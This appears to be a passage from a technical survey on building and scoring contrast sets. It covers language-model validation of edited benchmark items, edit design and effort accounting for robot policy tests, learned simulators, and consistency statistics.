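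Otmakhova and colleagues score a model by the percentage of cases where it gets either the original or the edited version right, but not both. The score isn't a drop in accuracy, because it also counts cases where the model gets only the edited version right. Five large language models averaged 2.9% on school mathematics problems across all the edits, but 12.8% on negation. GPT-5 had the lowest negation score, at 7%. Some of GPT-5's changes may be due to chance, since the team ran it with random sampling.

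GPT-4o was also one of the tested models, which could have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it wrote a kind of edit and how well it handled that kind, but this doesn't rule out a general advantage on text in its own style. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found such an advantage in machine translation, where each model that built and marked a test ranked itself higher than the other models ranked it. Using one model to write the edits and testing only others avoids the problem.

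### Language models as checkers

FLUKE relied on people to validate its edits, the step for which evaluators are most tempted to use a second language model. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested the effect of using a model for this step. It used BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and QFrBLiMP, the Quebec French counterpart. A language model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both datasets include every human judgement of their pairs, with about 20 judges for each of 348 English pairs and 12 for each of 1,693 French ones.

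Tang and Qu count a label as unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that the benchmark calls acceptable. This happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. An unsupported label isn't always wrong, since speakers of different dialects can disagree, but it is the kind of case that validation should bring to light. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately. Tang and Qu compared them with panels of human judges, using the remaining judges as the standard. The English results were:

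| Checker | Agreement with the majority of the remaining judges | Unsupported labels caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Three people | 0.919 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Language models, choosing | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.21–0.36 |
| Language models, rating | 0.812–0.901 | 0.38–0.52 | 0.09–0.19 |

The models that chose between sentences agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but caught less than half as many unsupported labels as one person. Both results are possible because nearly all the labels are good, so a checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time without catching any unsupported labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar problem with raw agreement across 21 judge models, where it exceeded agreement corrected for chance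 by 33 to 41 percentage points.

Rating the sentences separately caught more unsupported labels but produced many false alarms. Showing the models the intended label and asking whether native speakers would accept it did not help much either. The exact shares for English are uncertain because there were only 19 unsupported labels. The French results are less extreme. The models asked to choose caught 38% to 46% of unsupported labels, and one person caught 50%.

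The checkers tended to wrongly flag pairs that were also harder for the tested models, whereas random mistakes would mostly just waste good cases. Tang and Qu scored ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models did 18.9 points worse on the pairs flagged using Gemini's ratings than on the pairs accepted using those ratings. Every model did worse on the flagged pairs under all seven checkers (the three models under both methods, and a panel of all three). In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred "copinages" to "plugs" as the subject of a sentence, but six of the seven checkers flagged the pair and eight of the ten tested models got it wrong.

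Part of the gap arises because people also disagree about hard pairs. Pairs flagged by a single human judge were 13.7 points harder for the models, and those flagged by a majority of three were 21.7 points harder. Gemini's ratings therefore favoured the tested models more than one person's judgements would, but about as much as three people's. When the checkers chose between sentences instead, they flagged harder pairs than the three-person majority did. Tang and Qu suggest that checkers and tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though their experiment doesn't test this.

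Deleting every pair that Gemini's ratings flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. In French, this filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the remaining French pairs than on a version filtered by people, but in English the two filtered versions gave the same average. A Dutch replication, with methods fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points and a rise of 1.6 points beyond random deletion. In the main experiment, the ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapping places.

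An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can thus tolerate a biased checker. But evaluators usually use contrast sets to measure how much a model's performance drops from the original cases to the edited ones. If a language model filters only the edited cases, it will probably remove some of the hardest ones, which makes the drop look smaller.

### Strict checking and what it discards

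A stricter rule, which keeps an edit only if two language models both accept it, catches many more failed edits. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, needed edits that changed what a restaurant review implied about the food but not the service, or the reverse. To measure how well gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B could spot failures, Klein used CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews with edits by crowd workers, in which five other workers labelled the sentiment of each version. Klein gave the models the two versions in random order, without saying which was the original or what should have changed.

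Klein tested 529 pairs, including all 89 in which the edit had failed to change the intended sentiment. The two judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but kept only half of the successful ones. This filtering raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. Some of the successful edits they rejected had other faults, such as awkward wording, that the workers' labels did not cover.

The 94% depends on how many edits were good to begin with. If a share p of the edits is good, the share of accepted edits that is good is

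0.50p / (0.50p + 0.16(1 − p)).

With p = 0.83, this gives the observed 94%. If only half the generated edits were good, 76% of the edits the same judges accepted would be good, so strict filtering does not make up for a weak generator.

These judges were much better at catching failures than Tang and Qu's checkers, probably in part because a language model can recognise a change of sentiment more easily than it can predict where native speakers will reject a grammatical label. The rule for rejecting edits also matters, since one objection was enough in Klein's test. To find which errors the judges miss, Klein planted known errors in edits that both had accepted. The judges passed at most 10% of reversed opinions but between 52% and 88% of small factual changes, partly because the judging rule allowed these. A small factual change can reverse the answer to a reading comprehension question,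 so another task would need a different rule.

Klein did not test whether the successful edits that the judges discarded were harder for models. Tang and Qu's results make this a serious possibility, and because the judges discarded half of the successful edits, many hard ones could have been lost.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 judge models and 90 human participants assessed edits meant to change the answer. The judges that agreed most with the participants came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset did best on the original task but were among the worst at recognising changed answers. Wang and colleagues suspect contamination from the training data. This is a particular problem for contrast sets, because a judge trained on the original dataset may have learned the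 same shortcuts that the set should expose.

Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of edits they marked as changing the answer. They marked fewer than people did on SNLI but usually more on film reviews, so a fixed adjustment can't correct the bias. The human figures come from only 45 edits per dataset and generator, so individual comparisons are rough.

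Examples in the judge's prompt can also bias its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge of answers to questions about videos became far too lenient when most of its examples showed acceptance, which raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Examples that mostly showed rejection did not make it too harsh. Balancing the two kinds removed the inflation, but its verdicts on individual cases remained unreliable.

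### Dividing the work

People should choose the phenomena to test and approve the prompt for each, since these choices determine what the score measures. Ordinary programs can handle many behaviour-preserving edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) collects 68 edits to spelling, spacing, layout and wording, most of which need no language model and give identical output every time. A person still needs to check the paraphrases among them. In Tran's small trial, a language model judged that "What is the capital of France" meant the same as a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France".

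For each pivot, a language model can propose several edits meant to change the answer, and a program can discard those that change too much. A second model, from another family, can then answer each edited case without seeing the intended answer. When the two answers differ, a person should decide which answer is right. Tang and Qu also recommend human review, because many flagged cases are valid and hard.

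People also have to read cases on which the two models agree, since both models can make the same mistake. They can reasonably answer every case in a test set of about a thousand, as FLUKE's crowd workers did, or check a random sample of a larger set. If they find no errors in n sampled cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is about 1% for 300 cases.

That precision matters because a model that answers everything correctly will still fail a contrast set if even one of the set's labeled answers is wrong. In *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer checked 100 edits that a language model had accepted and found that 94 preserved the right answer. Most of the errors were shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral, which are easy to miss. If 6% of edits have wrong answers and the errors are independent, a set with four edits has a 22% chance of containing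 at least one wrong answer.

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* suggests using generated edits to find where a model fails, then having people write more edits of that kind. This is a sensible use of limited human time, as long as the second batch starts from new, randomly chosen pivots and the editors keep every valid edit, including those the model passes.

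## Choosing edits for a robot and counting the effort

Testing a language model on an edited question takes almost no effort, so most of the work in a text contrast set is writing it. A robot has to act out every case while a person watches and then puts the objects back. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite 100 human hours for 2,500 trials in the evaluation of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, or 2.4 minutes per trial. Evaluators therefore have to choose edits partly by how much work each one creates between trials. Anwar and colleagues wanted their robot contrast sets both to expose weaknesses and to estimate a policy's score on a random test set with less of this work.

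### Four kinds of edit

Anwar and colleagues label their four kinds of edit by whether the language of the instruction (ΔL) or the scene (ΔS) changes, adding a B if the correct behaviour changes too (ΔLB and ΔSB). The table shows these edits for the scene with the bowl, ramekin, plate and stove, starting from the pivot "put the bowl on the plate".

| Kind | Example edit | Correct behaviour | Error to look for | Moved by hand |
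|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔL | "Set the bowl down on the plate" | Same as the pivot | The new wording throws the arm off | Nothing |
| ΔLB | "Put the bowl on the stove" | Carry the bowl to the stove | The bowl goes to the plate | Nothing |
| ΔS | Move the ramekin to another corner, clear of the arm's path | Same as the pivot | The arm misses the bowl or reaches for the ramekin | Ramekin |
| ΔSB | Move the plate to the other side of the table | Carry the bowl to the plate's new place | The bowl lands where the plate used to be | Plate |

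"Behaviour" covers the robot's path as well as the result, so moving the plate changes the behaviour even though the bowl should still end up on it. The plate has to move far enough that a policy that has memorised its old place fails the success test.

Moving an object that the robot never touches can also make an instruction wrong. Some LIBERO-Spatial instructions identify the bowl as the one next to the ramekin, so moving the ramekin would leave the instruction describing the wrong bowl or none. In their navigation experiment, Anwar and colleagues counted a furniture move as behaviour-preserving only if both destinations in the instruction kept their meaning and the robot's route stayed the same.

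Comparing scores across kinds of edit is risky unless the evaluator reports how large each edit was. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on three tabletop tasks and found that it was most sensitive to the position of the objects and least sensitive to the height of the table. But the untrained positions were about six inches from the trained ones, while the untrained table height lay between two trained heights, an inch from each. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, got nearly the opposite result with a grasping policy trained in fixed conditions. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference.

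### Checks on an edited case

The edited task must still be possible. Swapping the two objects in "put the bowl on the plate" gives "put the plate on the bowl", which is an odd request that the gripper may not be able to carry out. Swapping works well for blocks on a table, because an arm can push either block towards the other.

Objects also have to stay within the arm's reach. Liao and colleagues planned to vary the object's position over an 11 × 11 grid, with three table heights and three camera positions, giving 1,089 combinations. Only 804 of these were within reach for each of two tasks. A third task used a block, a pot and its lid, which must not overlap at the start, and this left 723 combinations. An evaluator who doesn't check new positions could waste about a quarter of the trials or, worse, count them as policy failures.

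The success test needs editing along with the case. If the new instruction is "put the bowl on the stove" but the scoring program still checks for a bowl on the plate, it will fail a robot that obeys and pass one that ignores the change. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) avoids writing a success test for each instruction by comparing the robot's path before and after an edit. It defines five expected relations between the two paths. When applied to five VLA models on four simulated tasks, these relations detected several types of failure besides unfinished tasks. Comparing paths is useful for catching a policy that ignores an edit, but less useful for confirming that a policy responded correctly, since a path can change and still lead to the wrong place.

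An evaluator who saves work by leaving the scene as the last trial ended also needs to check the starting state. After a successful pivot, the bowl is already on the plate, so a reworded version of the same instruction is complete before the robot moves. "Put the bowl on the stove" would still be a real task, but the bowl would start on the plate instead of the table. The edited case would then differ from its pivot in both the instruction and the bowl's starting position, and either could cause a failure.

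Finally, the robot's cameras must show the change. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) states this condition for training data, but it applies equally to tests. The paper trains policies on pairs made up of a LIBERO scene and its mirrored version, which share an instruction but require different movements. If the two scenes look the same to the policy, it can't tell which movement is right, and we can't learn from a failure how it uses the scene.

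### Pushing blocks in simulation

Anwar and colleagues first tried their method in Language-Table, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. It has 696 distinct tasks in five categories, and each task has dozens of wordings. They drew 250 random cases and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The policy was a fairly simple network trained to imitate demonstrations.

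A simulator can reset a table instantly, so the cost in this experiment is hypothetical. Anwar and colleagues added up the distance, in metres, that objects moved during resets, as a stand-in for the work a person would do at a real table. They assumed that this person would not reset the scene between edits of the same pivot. That ruled out both kinds of behaviour-preserving edit, because the goal might already be met. They used four behaviour-changing edits instead:

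- exchanging the names of the block to push and the target block
- reversing a direction, such as "upper left" to "lower right"
- moving the target block
- moving the block to push

The policy's score was success weighted by path length, so a success counted for less if the route was needlessly long. A planner supplied the best route for comparison.

| Test | Trials | Distance moved | Metres per trial | Estimate of the random set's score |
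|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 250 | 281 m | 1.12 | (the standard) |
| Contrast sets with instruction edits | about 400 | 281 m | 0.70 | Too low |
| Contrast sets with scene edits | not stated | – | – | Too high |
| Contrast sets with both | about 380 | 281 m | 0.74 | Closest |
| New instructions without resetting | 250 | Far less | – | Poor |

The contrast sets with both kinds of edit allow about one and a half times as many trials (380 against 250), though an appendix to the paper describes the number as nearly double.

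The policy's average score on reversed directions was well below its overall average, while it did better than average when the block names were swapped or the block to push started somewhere else. In one case, the policy still pushed a block to the right after the edit changed the instruction from right to left. It seems to have relied more on which blocks the instruction named than on where they should go. Distance may also explain part of the drop. A block that the policy has just pushed to the right has further to travel when the next instruction sends it left, and a longer push gives the policy more chances to fail.

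The estimate from all four edits was accurate only because two errors cancelled out. For this policy, the instruction edits were harder than the random cases and the scene edits were easier. With two edits of each type, the errors might not cancel out for another policy, such as one that follows directions well but loses track of blocks that have moved. An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of a policy's average performance from the pivots alone, if they are a random sample, and use the edits to find weaknesses.

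The strategy in the table that takes the least effort resembles how researchers often demonstrate a robot. They keep giving new instructions and reset the scene only when an instruction is impossible. Anwar and colleagues found that this strategy estimated the random set's score worse than any of their contrast sets did. The instructions were a random sample, but most of the scenes were whatever the policy had left behind. Contrast sets have a milder version of this problem when nobody resets the scene between edits. Two policies given the same contrast set will soon face different scenes, which makes it harder to compare them fairly.

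### Guiding a robot around furniture

The second experiment used a LoCoBot, a real wheeled robot, in a mock studio apartment. Each instruction named two places for the robot to reach in order. Anwar and colleagues recruited five people, who each arranged the furniture as they liked, positioned the robot, and walked the route they wanted it to take while describing it aloud. This kept the researchers from making the cases too easy. The policy had trained mostly in simulation, then on a small number of real examples from one furniture arrangement that did not appear in the tests.

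The five arrangements were the pivots, and each received one edit of each kind. The ΔL edit reworded the instruction, and the ΔLB edit changed its second destination. For ΔS, the experimenters moved an object that did not affect the route. For ΔSB, they either moved a destination or put something in the robot's way. They ran each of the 25 cases three times, for 75 runs in total. A run scored 50% if the robot reached the first place and 100% if it reached both.

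Setting up a random case meant moving furniture an average of 8.8 metres, while all four edits of a pivot together took about one metre. By these averages, the five pivots took 44 metres and the 20 edited cases added about five. In the first version of the paper, which is still in circulation, Anwar and colleagues instead give 8.8 metres as the total for the whole random set and about one metre as the total for all 20 edits. The later version is more plausible, because an appendix describes a limit of 35 metres as too small for the full random set. The appendix also reports that contrast sets allow nearly three times as many trials within that limit, although the averages would suggest more than four times as many.

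The robot scored 13% higher on the behaviour-changing edits than on the contrast sets as a whole, and lower on the behaviour-preserving edits. When told to pass a lamp and some plants and stop at a bookshelf, it scored 100% over three runs with the original wording and 33% with a reworded version in the same room. Anwar and colleagues saw the same trend in other reworded instructions and suspect that the cause is the part of the network that encodes language.

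They conclude from the higher scores that the policy handles a changed destination well. The scoring does not really support this, because a robot that ignores the new destination still earns 50% for reaching the first destination. In the first version of the paper, the average on the random set was only 43%, so a policy could beat that average without responding to the edit. A separate score for the second destination, counting only runs that reached the first, would have shown whether the policy followed the change. There were also only five cases of each kind, so a few easy destinations could have produced the 13% difference.

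### What the savings rest on

Distance is a reasonable measure of the work of rearranging the apartment. Anwar and colleagues got similar results when they measured the seconds spent rearranging it instead, since the time rose almost in proportion to the distance. But neither measure includes the weight of the furniture, and a couch takes more effort to move than a small table. Both measures also leave out the work of returning the robot to its start, watching it perform the task, and writing and checking the edits.

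The time spent watching the robot can use up much of the saving. Suppose each trial takes t minutes to run and supervise, and moving objects takes k minutes per metre. Then n trials with D metres of moving take

T = nt + kD.

Contrast sets reduce only the second term. If t and k are both one minute, a random Language-Table trial takes 2.12 minutes and a contrast-set trial takes 1.74, so the time per trial falls by 18% while the distance falls by 34%. Running more trials within the same distance also adds time. The contrast sets in the simulation fitted 130 extra trials into the same 281 metres, and at OpenVLA's 2.4 minutes per trial these would take another five hours. In the apartment, every new random case required moving furniture 8.8 metres, so rearranging was probably a much larger share of the work and contrast sets probably saved more of it.

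The estimates also depend on how well the pivots represent the domain, because an edit that moves one object can do little to correct an unrepresentative set. For example, if none of the five participants left a narrow gap between two pieces of furniture, the edited rooms will rarely test the robot on one.

Five random pivots are also very few for estimating an average, and a sample that small could easily miss the true value by 20 percentage points. Anwar and colleagues compared the contrast sets' score with the score on those five pivots rather than with the policy's long-run performance, which they acknowledge experimenters can rarely measure. Some of the agreement between the two scores was guaranteed, because 15 of the 75 runs were on the pivots themselves. The 20 edited cases also add less information than 20 new random ones would, because each group of edits shares a room and most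 of a route. The experiment does show that a person who has already arranged a room can run several additional informative tests there with little extra work.

### Choosing the next trial with a model

Later researchers have tried to save trials by predicting the results of some from the results of others. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, train a small network, called a surrogate model, to predict how each policy will do on each task. After every batch of trials, the surrogate updates its predictions and picks the next policy and task to try. It scores each option as

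expected information gain / (λ × switching cost + 1),

where the switching cost is the work of changing from the current task to the new one, and λ sets how much that work counts. A highly informative trial can therefore lose to a slightly less informative one that needs no rearranging.

The method was tested by replaying existing results, including real trials of 4 policies on 29 tasks and of 5 policies on 81 tasks. For the same effort, it estimated average performance better than random selection, but it was only slightly better at predicting the full spread of outcomes.

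Liao and colleagues applied the idea to changes in the scene. They first ran all 2,331 feasible combinations of position, table height and camera position on a real arm, at about a minute each, so they had a result for every one. They then simulated an evaluator limited to 100 trials, who picks the first 30 at random and uses a surrogate model to choose the rest. This evaluator typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

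However, their selection rule does not account for the effort of switching between setups. A surrogate that selects a low table, then a high one, then a low one again could make each trial take much longer than a minute, and the replay would not show this. The contrast-set approach keeps the rearranging small but does not account for which trial would be most informative. The 2025 formula accounts for both, and an evaluator could apply it to a list of candidate edits.

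A surrogate saves trials by assuming that similar cases have similar results, but contrast sets look for places where this assumption fails. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" are nearly identical as text, so a surrogate trained on a policy's success at the first will probably predict success at the second. If it is confident enough, it won't select the trial that would reveal a failure. The 2025 study had a related problem with text representations that placed too much weight on nouns, and corrected it by giving extra weight to verbs. Including the kind of edit as an input would help, because the surrogate could then learn that a policy tends to fail when the destination changes.

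Liao and colleagues found that changing two factors at once reduced performance by roughly the sum of the losses from changing each factor alone. If this holds more widely, an evaluator can test edits one at a time and estimate the effects of combinations without running them. However, they changed only physical factors and kept the instruction for each task the same.

### Editing the camera image instead of the scene

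An evaluator can also edit the picture a robot sees without changing the physical table. RoboART, a system built by Majumdar and colleagues, uses an image generator to edit the first camera image of a trial, for instance by adding a bin or making the lighting blue. A vision-language model chooses the best of four attempts, or discards all four if none follows the request.

RoboART then measures how far the policy's internal representation of the edited image is from its representations of ordinary images, and marks the edited image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, in ordinary conditions, the share of anomalies matches the policy's known failure rate. If 70% of the images with blue light are anomalies, RoboART predicts a 30% success rate under blue light.

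This simple rule works surprisingly well. Majumdar and colleagues checked its predictions for two policies under 12 changed conditions, using more than 500 real trials. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of that error comes from imprecision in the measured success rates, since each condition had only about 20 real trials.

But RoboART never measures what the robot does, which makes it unsuitable for most contrast sets. If the plate moves to another familiar spot, the image may look ordinary while the policy still carries the bowl to the old spot. The method also cannot evaluate a change of instruction, and the policies in the experiment received a selected point in the image instead of a sentence. It is better suited to behaviour-preserving scene edits such as new lighting or clutter. Even there, it uses only the first image, misses invisible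 changes such as an object's weight, and can make contradictory edits to the overhead and wrist camera images.

### Running edits in a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, goes further by generating what the cameras would show after each of the robot's movements. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. An image editor changes the overhead view, a version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras, and the policy then acts on the generated images. The evaluator can also edit the instruction, so in principle the system can run all four kinds of robot edit.

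One test added a pink brush to the scene and changed the instruction from putting a banana in a bowl to putting the brush there. The policy still went for the banana. Many of its failures with new objects were of this type, which behaviour-changing edits are meant to reveal. However, the brush was new to the policy, so this edit went beyond its training.

Choromanski and colleagues checked their simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. For their best policy, it correctly predicted that new objects would lower success the most, followed by a new background and then extra clutter. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only a handful of conditions, so the ordering is a rough guide. The simulator consistently underestimated success rates. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from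 nowhere.

Other simulators err in the opposite direction. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause: its baseline model tended to show a completed task after the gripper had missed the object. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional physics simulator, not a real robot. These false successes do more harm to a contrast set than a constant bias, which would matter little because it would affect the pivot and the edits alike. False successes occur only when the policy fails, so if it fails more often on the edited cases, the simulator will count more failures as successes there and make the drop look smaller.

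High correlations with real results can also be misleading for this use. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies on the same 90 real sessions. These correlations show that a simulator can separate good policies from bad ones, which is easier than predicting whether one policy will respond correctly to one changed word. The second simulator also replays movements that the policy made in the real session. An edited case that nobody has run has no recorded movements, so a contrast set needs a simulator in which the policy reacts to the generated images.

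Ma and colleagues studied what makes such a simulator reliable, using 324,000 generated video segments that they joined into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. They found that following the robot's movements faithfully over a long episode mattered more than producing realistic pictures. An evaluator should therefore judge a simulator by how well it predicts the outcomes of real trials, including edited cases. A simulator trained mostly on episodes where the bowl ends up on the plate might, like the policy, generate that ending even when it is wrong.

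For now, learned simulators are most useful for screening many edits before running some of them on the robot. The real trials should include a random selection of the edits that the policy passed in simulation, because otherwise the evaluator will never find the failures that the simulator missed. Some edits are too dangerous to try on the robot without simulating them first. Choromanski and colleagues generated a scene with a person's hand near a red block and told the robot to grab the block quickly. In the simulation, the gripper touched the hand. They then rebuilt the scene with props instead of a person, and the real robot behaved the same way.

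## Scoring whole sets

An evaluator can summarise the results by accuracy on the edited cases, by the difference between that accuracy and accuracy on the pivots, and by contrast consistency, which requires every member of a set to be right. A model can do well on the first two measures and fail completely on the third.

### What each score shows

If a task has only two possible answers and each set pairs a pivot with one behaviour-changing edit, a model that ignores the edit gives both members of a pair the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, and its consistency is 0% because it never gets both members right. These scores are the same however well it does on the pivots, since a model that gets 90% of the pivots right gets 10% of the edited cases right.

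The table compares four imaginary models on such pairs.

| Model | Pivots right | Edited cases right | Change | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores edits, right on most pivots | 90% | 10% | −80 points | 0% |
| Ignores edits, right on half the pivots | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses every answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| Gets half the pairs fully right and half fully wrong | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

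The last three models have the same accuracy, show no drop, and differ only in consistency. The second model could easily occur in practice. For instance, a parser that always chose the verb would score 50% both before and after the edits in the 2020 parsing set, so an evaluator who looked only for a drop would find nothing wrong with it.

Consistency also doesn't distinguish between getting one member of a pair wrong and getting both wrong. The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts. For the 2020 parser that Gardner and colleagues tested, these are 26 pairs with both sentences right, 71 with only the original right, 43 with only the edited version right, and 10 with neither right. Readers can calculate the other scores from these counts, including the one that Otmakhova and colleagues use for FLUKE, which adds the two counts of pairs with only one sentence right.

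Behaviour-preserving edits, such as paraphrases, need to be scored separately. A model that ignores these edits gets both members of a pair right or both wrong, so its consistency on these pairs equals its accuracy on the pivots. If half the pairs in a test are paraphrases, a model that ignores every edit can reach 50% consistency overall.

Tasks with partial credit also need a rule for which answers count as correct. For DROP and Quoref, Gardner and colleagues counted a set as consistent if every answer in it scored above 0.8 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. A stricter cutoff would have lowered the consistency score for the same model.

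### Larger sets give lower scores

Consistency falls as sets grow, even if the model and the difficulty of the cases stay the same. If a model gets each case right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k cases in a set right with probability p^k. At 90% accuracy, this gives 81% for pairs, 59% for sets of five and 35% for sets of ten. The same arithmetic applies to reliable@k, which credits a language model only if it handles all k versions of an instruction.

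Consistency scores on the 2020 datasets therefore can't be compared fairly. PERSPECTRUM's 78.8% is for pairs, while BoolQ's 59.0% is for sets that average nearly six cases, including the pivot. If errors were independent and all sets were the same size, the BoolQ model's accuracies would give a consistency of only about 17%, so its errors must have been heavily concentrated in certain sets. That makes sense, because all the questions in a set are about the same paragraph, and a model that has understood the paragraph will tend to answer them all correctly.

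An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by scoring each edit as a pair with its pivot, then averaging the pairs within each set. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, also recommend pairs where possible. The full-set score is still worth reporting if the sets are all the same size.

Random variation in a model's answers lowers consistency in a similar way. Suppose a model gets each member of a pair right 80% of the time. It will get both right in 64% of single attempts, but if the evaluator takes the majority answer over many attempts, the model will pass the pair every time. Evaluators can legitimately use single attempts to measure what a user gets from one request, or majority answers to measure what the model can do when chance is averaged out.

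*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reducing this variation by repeating each question. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even make the average score less precise. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half.

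### Comparing consistency with the accuracies

A low consistency score might just reflect low accuracy. To check, an evaluator can compare the score with the product of the accuracy on the pivots and the accuracy on the edited cases. This product is the consistency expected if success on one member of a pair were independent of success on the other. If the two accuracies are a and b, consistency can't exceed the smaller of them or fall below a + b − 1. The table applies this to the five 2020 datasets that consist of pairs.

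| Dataset | Original × edited accuracy | Product | Observed consistency | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.938 × 0.842 | 0.79 | 0.778 | 0.780–0.842 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 0.903 × 0.857 | 0.77 | 0.788 | 0.760–0.857 |
| Parsing | 0.647 × 0.460 | 0.30 | 0.173 | 0.107–0.460 |
| ROPES | 0.477 × 0.325 | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0–0.325 |
| MC-TACO | 0.380 × 0.140 | 0.05 | 0.080 | 0–0.140 |

Parsing stands out because the parser got both sentences right in only 26 of the 150 pairs. Independent errors would have left about 45 such pairs, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Consistency this far below the product of the two accuracies is typical of a model that gives both members of a pair the same answer, because it then gets one wrong whenever it gets the other right.

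With accuracies this high, any consistency score on IMDb had to fall between 0.780 and 0.842. The product of the two accuracies also lies in that narrow range, so we can learn little about the model from the score being close to it. The observed score of 0.778 is slightly below the minimum, even allowing for rounding, so the two accuracies can't both describe the same 488 pairs.

The likely explanation is a mismatch that affects most of the table. The first factor is accuracy on the whole original test set, while consistency depends on the pivots, which are often only a sample of that set. Johnson and Marasović also use accuracy on the full set in place of accuracy on the pivots, and they state their assumption that the two are similar. If the pivots were harder than average, the product is too high. The parsing result avoids this problem because Gardner and colleagues measured the 64.7%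 on the pivots. Measuring accuracy on the pivots would also avoid it in new tests.

Consistency slightly above the product is weak evidence that a model understands the edits, because some pairs are harder than others, which makes successes cluster. A model might have a 90% chance of getting each case right in half the pairs and a 50% chance in the other half, with independent errors within every pair. Its accuracy is then 70%, so the product is 0.49, but its consistency is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53. Varied difficulty can also hide a model's tendency to repeat its answer. If that tendency lowers consistency by four points and varied difficulty raises it by four, consistency will equal the product.

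Johnson and Marasović turn the comparison into a probability. They take the total number of right answers, a, as given and ask how many ways there are to distribute them over n pairs so that exactly c pairs are complete. The answer is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first term chooses the complete pairs, the second chooses the pairs that get one of the remaining right answers, and the third chooses which member of each of those pairs is right. Dividing by C(2n, a), the number of ways to distribute the right answers with no restriction, gives the probability of c complete pairs. Relative consistency is the total probability of all values up to the one observed.

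The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser's relative consistency is close to 0% and the ROPES model's is 97.8%. The MC-TACO model has the lowest consistency of all, yet its relative consistency is 95.2%. Johnson and Marasović's formula treats all cases as equally difficult, so ordinary variation in difficulty would also produce high values. They are therefore too generous in taking the MC-TACO result to mean that the model has generalised well within the few cases it can handle. A value near zero is much more informative, because variation in difficulty would raise it.

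In their results for CondaQA, a reading dataset about negation, consistency varied with the kind of edit. UnifiedQA-v2 was about 67% accurate on each of the three kinds of pair, so its consistency would be about 45% if its correct answers within a pair were independent. Its actual consistency was 58% when the edit only paraphrased the negation, 43% when it changed what was negated, and 42% when it removed the negation. A model that tends to repeat its answer would produce this pattern, scoring above 45% on the paraphrases and slightly below it on the other edits.

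### Testing the difference between pivots and edits

The parser's accuracy fell by 18.7 points after the edits, and an evaluator will want to know whether chance could explain such a drop. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which exactly one member is right. If the edits had no effect on difficulty, these pairs should split about evenly between the two members. With b pairs where only the pivot is right and c where only the edited case is right, the test statistic is

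(b − c)² / (b + c).

For the parser, this is (71 − 43)² / (71 + 43) = 784 / 114 = 6.9. A value that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the edited sentences were harder for the parser.

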